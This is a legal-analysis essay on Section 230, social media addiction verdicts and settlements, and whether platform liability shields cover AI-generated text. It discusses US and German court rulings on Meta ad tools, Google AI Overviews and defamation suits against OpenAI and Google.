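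The verdict was not unanimous. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, adds that K.G.M.'s life had been "full of trauma" and that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope. But appeals courts usually defer to juries about what caused an injury, so the companies' legal arguments probably have a better chance on appeal.

After the trial, Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on 9 June, finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She had also rejected a First Amendment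 defence before the trial. According to LexBlog, she reasoned that endless scroll was not comparable to a publisher's choice of what to include in a compilation, the kind of choice *Moody* protects. Meta and Google both said they would appeal.

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta and imposed a $375 million penalty. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a youth mental health fund, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The New Mexico case is weaker evidence about addictive design than the Los Angeles verdict, though commentators often mention the two together. The New Mexico jury found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and enabled child sexual exploitation on them. A false statement by Meta is Meta's own speech, so the state could make that part of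 its case without separating a feature from the posts it delivers.

### The Massachusetts test

No appeals court has yet reviewed the Los Angeles verdict, but Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, considered similar claims in April. The state had sued Meta for designing Instagram to induce compulsive use by children and for misleading the public about its safety. The court unanimously held in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 did not bar the claims.

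The court did not rely on *Lemmon*, the speed filter case, because in its view that case did not concern publishing at all, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay control how Meta publishes other people's posts. Instead, it decided that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if the claim concerns the dissemination of information and seeks to hold the company liable for harm from the information itself. The state's claim met the first condition but not the second. Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* quotes the court's description of the claim as "indifferent as to the content published".

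Meta argued that the features could not addict anyone without content. The court answered that a feature may need some content to work even though the harm doesn't come from what the content says.

Goldman thinks this distinction is false. A newspaper's editors decide whether to run a story, whether to put it on the front page and how large to make the headline, and he regards these as one editorial decision. If the law protected only the choice of story, plaintiffs would always say they were suing over its presentation, and Section 230 would be "dead".

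The newspaper comparison works well for ranking, which is how Judge Keenan used it in the Charleston case. It is less convincing for a notification sent at two in the morning, though Goldman would count the timing of delivery as editorial too. Goldman's prediction also seems too pessimistic. The contractor whose neighbours read that he was convicted of fraud could not use the Massachusetts test, because the accusation injures him however the platform presents it. Most defamation claims would fail for the same reason. The test mainly allows claims about how much people use a service. Those claims are numerous and expensive, but they leave much of the immunity in place.

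Meta asked the US Supreme Court in June for more time to seek review.

### A shield that may arrive after the trial

Massachusetts let Meta appeal before trial. In federal court, where about 2,400 similar suits were pending by August, Meta could not.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, had examined the platforms' features and decided that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta appealed immediately. A party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but the *collateral order doctrine* is a narrow exception. It allows an early appeal from a ruling that conclusively settles an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review after trial.

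An appeal after trial comes too late for a defendant with *immunity from suit*, because the trial has already happened. A defendant with only a *defence to liability* can wait for that appeal, since the appeals court can still overturn the judgment.

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit held on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta had cited a sentence in the statute that first forbids anyone to bring a "cause of action" under an inconsistent state law and then forbids courts to impose liability under one. It argued that the first half would be unnecessary if Congress meant only to prevent liability. Nguyen replied that the first half might refer to suits for a court order instead of damages, and that legislators sometimes repeat themselves to be safe. Congress has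 explicitly granted immunity from suit in other laws, such as one on emergency medical products. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

Nguyen found that Meta's appeal also failed the other two requirements. Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the question, and she could not answer it without looking closely at the facts of each claim.

Mike Masnick disputes the history in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*. He cites Jeff Kosseff's research, which suggests that the negotiators who finished the bill added the disputed sentence specifically to prevent litigation. EFF lawyer Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, also objects that Nguyen did not discuss a passage in *Roommates.com* where the full Ninth Circuit wrote that the statute protects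 websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

These are good arguments about what Congress wanted, but Masnick concedes that the older rulings he cites had not squarely decided whether a company can appeal immediately. Supreme Court precedent also generally requires an explicit guarantee that no trial will occur, and the disputed sentence is not very explicit.

The practical objection is the cost of litigation. In the formula for collateral censorship, *L* includes legal fees as well as damages, so a small forum certain to win after a $500,000 trial has the same financial reason to delete a post as one that expects to lose a $500,000 judgment. Meta can afford the trial, but EFF points out that Section 230 also protects community message boards and people who host comments on their blogs. If they cannot count on ending a weak case early, they may remove lawful posts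 as soon as somebody threatens to sue. Masnick cites Roommates.com, which lost part of its immunity and spent four more years in court before winning.

The ruling has a smaller effect than some of this criticism implies. A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 before the parties exchange evidence, and most hosts sued over an ordinary post should still win dismissal at that stage. A defendant can also ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked once, and Gonzalez Rogers refused. After her later rulings, Meta appealed without asking. The ruling therefore matters most when a trial judge makes a mistake or the law is unsettled, and the law on design claims is very unsettled.

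Early appeals can also hurt plaintiffs. Nguyen quoted the Supreme Court's worry that defendants may use them to burden an opponent with "cost and delay". Meta appealed in 2024, and the court took until August 2026 to decide that it could not hear the appeal.

### The settlement with the states

The ruling left in place a trial that Meta had tried to postpone. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began presenting their case in Oakland on 18 August. Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general on 26 August, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified.

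According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years. That rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) adds that the deal includes $459.3 million for unrelated privacy claims and that Meta denied wrongdoing.

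Meta also agreed to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta will silence notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and stop showing them like counts. Minors will be able to choose a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor will check compliance. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that it does not directly affect the suits by individuals and school districts.

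The timing fits the critics' claim that a company that can't appeal early will feel pressure to settle. But Meta had other reasons to settle, since the states were demanding $1.4 trillion, by Stanciuc's account, and it had already lost before two juries. Because the case settled, no appeals court will use it to decide whether Section 230 covers endless scroll.

### Can a feature do harm without its content?

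A simple way to approach the problem is to imagine the same feature with different content. If Brown had pointed his camera at the floor of the car, the Speed Filter would have been just as dangerous. But an endless feed of blank pages would addict nobody, so Meta is right that a feed needs content people want to see.

How much the particular content matters, however, depends on the injury. Judge Lindley dismissed the Buffalo claims partly because watching cat videos doesn't turn anyone into a murderer, but a child can lose sleep watching them. Lost sleep and compulsive use can come from almost any entertaining material, whereas body dysmorphia probably depends more on pictures of other people's bodies. The Los Angeles jury compensated K.G.M. for several kinds of injury together, which gives the companies an argument on appeal even if the distinction between design and content survives.

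Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media. Scientific American reports that participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites. Since the sites still carried the same posts, the result suggests that design features affect use independently of content. But the study was small and measured time, not injury. It also removed all the features together, so it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations, which the Los Angeles jurors had to disregard, from the effect of the others.

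Another test is what the company would have to do to avoid liability. The Ninth Circuit bars claims based on a duty to monitor other people's content. Meta can turn off notifications at night without reading any posts, so a duty to do that is not a duty to monitor content. The settlement also requires Meta to respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta was free to promise this, but Section 230 would probably bar a lawsuit over slow responses, because Meta would have to judge each post.

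| What the plaintiff blames | Can the company fix it without reviewing posts? | Does the harm depend on what the posts contain? | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speed filter with rewards | Yes | No | No (*Lemmon*) |
| Endless scroll and autoplay | Yes | Probably not for lost sleep; more likely for body dysmorphia | No in Massachusetts or before Judge Kuhl; the Ninth Circuit has not decided |
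| Notifications | Yes, if the complaint is about their number or timing | Rarely, unless one leads to a particular harmful message | No in Massachusetts; yes for the drug dealer's reply in *Dyroff* |
| Failure to remove a harmful post | No | Yes | Yes |

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted by Scientific American, gives the best defence of the plaintiffs' position. He argues that Congress wanted to spare intermediaries the crushing burden of moderating content, and that suing a company for building a certain feature imposes no such burden. He compares social media to a slot machine that buzzes in your pocket when your friends start playing and spins again unless you opt out. His account of Section 230's purpose seems right, at least for features that work the same way whatever the posts contain.

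Holding users' attention does not prove that a feature is defective. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, points out that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep their audience. Goldman notes that users who benefit from a feature are not heard at the trial. The *Restatement*'s test for a design defect is easier to meet for autoplay, which a company can switch off by default, than for the feed as a whole. An older obstacle is that product liability traditionally covers tangible products and not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains in arguing that California should extend it to platform features. The jury in K.G.M.'s case found the companies negligent. A court that applied strict liability to a feed would go considerably further, because the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness.

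## Do the platform shields cover text and images that an AI system generates?

In the design cases, plaintiffs had to separate what a platform had built from what its users had posted. This seems easier with a chatbot's answer, because no user posted it. But the answer usually draws on the user's prompt, on training text written by other people, and sometimes on web pages that the system has just looked up. If the harmful part came from one of these sources, the company can argue that it only passed on someone else's information.

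### Who created the answer?

A chatbot on a website probably counts as an interactive computer service, and a libel claim over its answer clearly treats the company as a publisher. Section 230 protection therefore depends on whether another information content provider provided the information.

Only a "person or entity" can be such a provider. A model is not a legal person, so the candidates are the people and companies involved with it. Because anyone responsible even "in part" qualifies, a developer has to show that its own part in an answer was too small to count as creation or development. Showing that the user also helped to create the answer would help it little.

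The argument against coverage is that the AI system creates the content, rather than passing on someone else's. Nobody typed the furniture shop assistant's false accusation of fraud against the contractor, and no website contained it. An article in Reason treats the chatbot as the information content provider and reports that Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, does not think it covers AI output. Cox's opinion is some evidence of what the law was for, but he gave it decades after the vote, and judges interpret the text that Congress passed.

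GZERO Media quotes Justice Gorsuch as saying during the *Gonzalez* argument in 2023 that AI generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He was using words from the statute's definitions, which list what a protected service's software may do. But a remark during oral argument is not a ruling, and a summary of a news article is much closer to "digesting" than a poem is.

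The same list includes "translate". A translation may share no words with the original, yet Congress evidently regarded translating as something an intermediary might do, so new wording alone can't make a service the creator. But the list only defines which companies count as services. It leaves open whether the text their software produces is still somebody else's information.

Clause (c)(2), which shields services that remove offensive material, offers AI companies even less protection. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, points out that the clause is written for platforms that moderate someone else's content and that it requires good faith.

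### What other people contribute

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the legal scholar Jess Miers made one of the best-known arguments that the shields cover AI output. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and compared it to a search engine or an autocomplete function.

The strength of this argument depends on what the prompt contains. If a user asks a chatbot to turn "my neighbour stole my bicycle" into a polite letter, the user has supplied the accusation, whereas the customer who asked about shelves supplied none. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Roommates.com* that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did *not* steal an artwork. A chatbot that only improves the letter's style resembles the website that corrects spelling.

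Leading questions are harder. Suppose a user asks why the contractor was convicted of fraud, and the model replies with a court, a date and a prison sentence. The user introduced the false idea, but the model confirmed it and added details that make it more believable. Since responsibility "in part" is enough, the developer would probably be responsible for at least those details.

A second argument is that a model just rearranges its training data, which other people wrote. The Daily Journal cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's reply that human speech also consists of rearranged words and patterns, and that this does not excuse a person who assembles them into a libel. The argument is stronger when a model reproduces a false passage it has memorised, because the libel existed before the model did, but the developer would have to find the passage in an enormous data set.

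The argument for coverage is strongest for AI search tools, which retrieve web pages and summarise them. If a newspaper wrongly reports that the contractor was convicted, and an AI summary repeats the report accurately, the summary has not contributed to the falsehood. Under the material contribution test, the company behind the tool should have a good defence.

Even then, a judge could decide that compiling is a form of creation. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) quotes a ruling against LiveRamp, which plaintiffs said offered files on individuals for sale. The court held that LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating or developing those files. A summary is also a compilation, but the LiveRamp plaintiffs objected to the files themselves, while someone who sues over an accurate summary of a false article objects to a claim the article already made.

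Fortune (2025) interviewed Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, about a bill to exclude AI from Section 230. He expected judges to apply the shield as broadly as they could, and noted that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". That reasoning comes from cases about ranking and matching software, which left users' posts unchanged, and it is much less persuasive for software that writes the post.

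### From quotation to composition

It helps to arrange outputs by how much the AI system adds to what other people supplied.

| Output | Example | What the system adds | Is Section 230 likely to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The assistant repeats a customer's review word for word | The choice of passage | Yes, if the quotation is accurate and names the right person |
| Search snippet | Two lines of an article appear under a link | The choice of passage and where to cut it | Usually, unless the cut changes the meaning |
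| Summary | A paragraph condenses five articles about the contractor | New wording, and any connection between the articles | Uncertain; the case is better if each claim appears in a source |
| Rewritten advertisement | A tool turns a seller's sentence into ten advertisements | Wording, images and possibly new claims | Doubtful, especially for new claims |
| Free composition | The assistant answers the question about shelves | Everything except the topic | Very unlikely |

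The law firm Crowell describes a similar range in its advice to clients, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). It considers the defence stronger when AI organises users' content than when AI makes a new statement, and warns that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content. It wrote in August 2026 that courts had not yet decided how Section 230 applies to many of these newer features.

The legal test concerns the source of the unlawful part, so the amount of new wording is only a rough guide. A system can summarize an article accurately in entirely new words without adding anything defamatory. If it attributes a verbatim quotation to the wrong person, the false attribution comes entirely from the system, even though the quoted words do not.

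A company does not lose its shield merely by using AI. Moderation is a publisher's task whether a person or a program does it, and in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts.

Some of Crowell's advice recalls the Prodigy problem. The firm suggests that platforms avoid prompt designs and defaults that steer outputs according to their content. Taken literally, this would discourage a company from instructing its summary tool to leave out unproven criminal accusations. That incentive exists only for the cases in the middle of the table, though, because a developer that has no shield for a free composition can't lose one by making its model more careful.

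The furniture shop might have a better argument for protection than the laboratory. If the laboratory's model composed the accusation, the shop could say that the information came from another provider, the laboratory. If a court agreed, the contractor would have a claim against the laboratory but not the shop. The shop's argument is weaker if its own instructions helped cause the error, for instance by telling the assistant always to give a definite answer.

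### Two scams before one judge

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled on two lawsuits against Meta over "pump-and-dump" schemes. Fraudsters had advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook to raise the price and sell their own shares at a profit. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* quotes both rulings at length.

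In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, an AI tool Meta offers advertisers. An advertiser can type in a promise of huge weekly returns, and the tool produces a set of advertisements with additional text, images and videos. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written the text "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not protect Meta if the allegations were true.

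He relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a case in the same court brought by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest over scam advertisements that used his image. The judge in *Forrest* had accepted that Meta could lose its shield by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more responses. According to Crowell, both decisions left the size of Meta's contribution as a question of fact, and neither set a fixed rule.

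In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that fraudsters had used their likenesses to fake their endorsement of the investments, and they blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the advertisements. Seeborg applied *Dyroff* and *Grindr* and dismissed their claims, because the fraudsters alone had chosen to use the likenesses and lie about the endorsements. He called the amplification "nothing more than an averment of facilitation".

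The two results fit the material contribution test, since writing a lie contributes to it in a way that spreading it does not. They also fit the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Calise*, which protected Meta over fraudulent advertisements written by others. But the *Bouck* reasoning is too broad if it makes Meta responsible for every word its tool produces. If the tool only made the fraudster's promise of huge returns sound more attractive, the falsehood was still the fraudster's, but if it invented a record of past profits, Meta helped to create the fraud. The investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements, but the case ended before anyone could test this with evidence.

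The cases also differed in what the plaintiffs alleged, which may not reflect what Meta did. The next victims of such a scheme will probably allege that AI wrote the advertisement, whether or not they can know this before seeing Meta's records. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of an article by two of its lawyers, reports that courts generally seem more reluctant to apply the shield at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Since the Ninth Circuit no longer lets defendants appeal immediately over Section 230, an allegation that AI wrote the advertisement may be enough to start an expensive exchange of evidence.

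Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 protects a model's output only when it repeats existing material verbatim. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a 2024 article from Harvard, predicted that courts would deny the shield to AI systems that materially contribute to content, and that this would thwart the growth of internet-based AI. *Bouck* is only an early ruling by a trial judge, but it supports the first prediction. It provides no evidence for the second.

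### Losing the shield does not make a company liable

The *Bouck* investors overcame Section 230 in March by arguing that Meta had helped write the false advertisements, but they lost their case in June. Meta argued that under this theory they were suing over false statements that had led them to buy shares, and that the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars certain state-law claims of that kind. Seeborg agreed. The investors could avoid the Act only by claiming that Meta's statements had not mattered to their decision to buy, and then their case would fail anyway. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason.

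The investors could still have brought a claim under federal securities law, but Goldman doubted they would, because such claims are hard to plead.

A company outside Section 230 loses only that defence. The plaintiff still has to prove a tort, including any fault it requires, and another law may bar the claim. In March, for example, Seeborg rejected the investors' contract claim because Meta's terms of service made no binding promise to keep scams off its platforms. Similarly, the July ruling against Google only allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements to continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

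Fault was already a difficult issue in *Bouck*. Seeborg thought that even a "cursory look" at the advertisement would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that software, not a person, had reviewed it. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman criticised him for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. That question will come up often, because nobody at an AI company reads most of what its models write.

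### The Munich injunction

European courts have examined AI summaries more directly. On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and its subsidiary a temporary injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026).

When people typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, Google's summary above the ordinary results. It began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious practices and included advice not to pay unjustified bills. The system had connected the publishers with unrelated companies. The summary's leading source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

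Google argued that it was merely a search engine showing other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges held that an AI Overview was Google's own content because it reworded and rearranged the results and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also compare the overview with those pages without contacting the people who wrote them. The judges added that people need search engines to find anything on the internet but can manage without overviews.

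Google pointed out that readers could check the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful by itself even if the article inside corrects it. They also said that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

The judgment is most convincing on who would otherwise be responsible. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against a falsehood that took some research to disprove. In *Zeran*, Chief Judge Wilkinson could at least assume that a person had written the messages and remained accountable for them, but there was no such person in the Munich case.

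The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs. In *Moody*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its feed as expression if they followed the platform's own standards.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood, but not the theory of liability, as "ordinary enough". The decision is narrower than it may sound. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, but the publishers received no damages, and this kind of injunction does not require fault. The judges prohibited eight of the ten statements that the main plaintiff listed. They left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. Google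 announced an appeal on 12 June and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal decision had appeared by early December.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and conversational AI Mode named cheap imitations of its perfumes. The judges rejected the claim. They thought a reasonably attentive user would recognise the AI text as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content. They also found that Google did not control the content of the text, which depended on what other people had published.

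SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, says both cases raise the same basic question of when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement. But the two courts were applying different laws. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and few people would think that Google was selling perfume. The facts also differed, because the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that the linked websites had made, while the Munich overview invented a connection. Both results are therefore compatible with a rule that makes liability depend on what the system added.

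The courts disagree about control. The Munich judges stressed that only Google could influence its AI, while the Berlin judges stressed that Google did not steer the answers. Both are accurate, since Google designs the system but does not decide what it will write about a particular publisher or perfume. The Munich view seems preferable for false statements, because only Google can correct the system.

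A court in Aachen followed the Munich court on 24 September. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that when a colleague searched for a doctor's name together with the German word for a suspension from work, Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and it did not act on a lawyer's letter either. The court prohibited the statements less than four weeks after the doctor learned of them, and remarked that Google could have discovered the error by putting his objections to its own AI.

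The order is temporary, but Google's knowledge of the doctor's complaints helped to justify it, whereas Zeran's complaints to AOL did not help his case.

### Why the hosting safe harbour fits poorly

The Munich judges also held that Google could not use the hosting safe harbour in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which protects the storage of information "provided by a recipient of the service". Usually, the recipient is a user who uploads a post. When someone asks an AI system a question, they provide the prompt, but the company provides the answer. A company could stretch the wording to cover a user's own text that the system stores or repeats, but hardly to cover an accusation the user never made.

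The condition that a host remove illegal items after notice is also hard to apply, because it assumes that an item stays in one place. Google's AI writes new text for every search, so its answers are not reliably repeatable, as LG Berlin II noted. Deleting one answer does not stop the system from generating a similar one. In Munich, a search eight days after the publishers' first complaint still produced a similar text. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of the same kind. An effective remedy therefore has to change how the system answers, which is closer to repairing a product than to taking down a post.

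Courts can issue injunctions even against a protected host, so the safe harbour matters more for damages, which the publishers did not seek in these proceedings.

The safe harbour can cover AI-generated text if a person posts it on another service. If a German customer copies the shop assistant's false accusation into the home-improvement forum, the customer has provided it, so the forum has the same protection as for any other user's post. The same is true of an American forum under Section 230.

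## Who is liable when an AI system says something false?

A forum that hosts a copy of the shop assistant's accusation is shielded from liability, so the contractor would have to sue someone closer to the source. Even if the laboratory and the furniture shop are not shielded, he still has to prove defamation. American judges have so far applied ordinary defamation law to AI output, and that law assumes that somebody chose the words. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the court took this approach in the first case to reach judgment.

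### What the plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him, was at fault and caused him harm.

*Publication* requires at least one reader besides the victim, so someone who asks a chatbot about himself has no claim unless another person also received the falsehood. In a court filing, OpenAI argued that even an answer to another user is not publication, because ChatGPT helps users write drafts that they own and promise to verify. This argument makes sense for a user who wants help with a press release, but less sense for the furniture shop's customer, who wanted to know whom to hire and could reject the contractor without publishing anything.

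Proving publication can be difficult because conversations with a chatbot are private. The victim may learn of the falsehood only if a reader mentions it, and can usually get the company's records only in discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence.

The *statement of fact* requirement excludes jokes, fiction and anything else that a reasonable reader would not take literally. AI companies rely on this requirement when they point to their warnings that AI systems can make mistakes. *Falsity* is often easy to show, since many of the AI-generated statements in dispute are made up.

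The level of *fault* a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person has to prove negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure has had to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term has little to do with ill will.

States also differ on what damage a plaintiff must prove. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of accusation (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Tennessee requires proof of harm but accepts emotional distress.

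### A reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. After more prompts, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

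Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds that Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length.

Cason held that the summary had no defamatory meaning. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and he knew that the model's data ended before the lawsuit began. A reasonable reader in his position would have checked the summary before treating it as fact. Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl didn't believe the summary, which might not matter elsewhere. Adams points out that a plaintiff in Delaware doesn't have to show that any reader believed the statement.

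Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would invent things. She replied that his argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert who called the company's precautions "industry-leading".

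As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports his argument that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods. But a company can know that some answers will be wrong without knowing that a particular answer is wrong, just as a newspaper editor knows that next year's issues will contain mistakes.

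Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He had not requested a retraction either, which ruled out punitive damages.

Cason was right that releasing an imperfect product is not in itself negligent. A better-prepared plaintiff would have challenged a specific failure, such as ChatGPT summarising a document after replying that it could not open it. Goldman considers the lawsuit so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also notes that a test based on industry practice favours OpenAI, because OpenAI largely sets that practice.

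### Warnings and lost customers

On the first ground, Goldman points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a libel claim, nobody can win one against an AI company. AEI, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in Cason's ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". But a warning is easy to add, and a company that could escape liability by adding one would have less reason to make its answers accurate.

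Besides receiving a general warning, Riehl knew that the system could not open the document and that its data was too old, and he had inside knowledge of the foundation. Most people who look up a local business have no such clues.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is a better test. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had seen on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview cited sources that contained no such claim.

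Wolf River alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after its chief executive explained that the claim in Google's AI overview was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with evidence of financial loss. If these allegations are true, readers believed the overview despite any warning that came with it. Google can still argue that they were unreasonable to believe it, but that is hard to argue about a feature it places at the top of the page to answer people's questions.

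Wolf River may also have a more specific theory of negligence than Walters had. A system that compared its summary with the cited pages might have caught the error, and the Munich court thought Google could make such a comparison.

No judge had ruled on these points when a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. Google had tried to move it to federal court in June 2025 but missed a 30-day deadline that began in March, when Wolf River sent a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses. The case was still pending in February 2026, when Baughman (2026) discussed it in *Defamation by chatbot*. She is one of the lawyers for Robby Starbuck, whose own case against Google has progressed further.

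### Whose state of mind counts?

To prove actual malice in an American court, a plaintiff has to show that the person responsible for the publication within the organisation knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At a newspaper, that person might be a reporter or an editor, but nobody at Google reads an AI answer before the user does.

Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had a criminal conviction and had shot a man in the leg, and an accusation of raping a minor. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She considered two ways people at Google might be at fault.

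One possibility is that Google designed the system to defame Starbuck. His evidence is the chatbot's own output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. He also relied on its output to show publication, citing its figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant lying. Adams let both allegations stand because a Delaware plaintiff needs only a possible claim at this stage, not a probable one. This output is very weak evidence, because a model that invents convictions could also have invented this account of its design. Google's own records would be a far better guide to how many people saw the false statements about Starbuck.

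It is more believable that someone at the company knew about a falsehood if the victim had reported it. Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023, and a Google employee corresponded with him for two months before writing that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department, both before the first of the 22 statements. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected the system but did nothing. Proof of this would support a finding of actual malice. Walters had no comparable evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl.

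An AI system writes each answer afresh, so a company told about one false claim may not know that others are coming. Four of Starbuck's 22 entries concern the false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. A letter about that claim would be good evidence of fault if Google's system later repeated it, but Google would not learn from it that the system was about to invent a shooting. Starbuck could reply, more convincingly with each complaint, that a company is reckless if it knows its system keeps inventing crimes about one man and still lets it answer questions about him.

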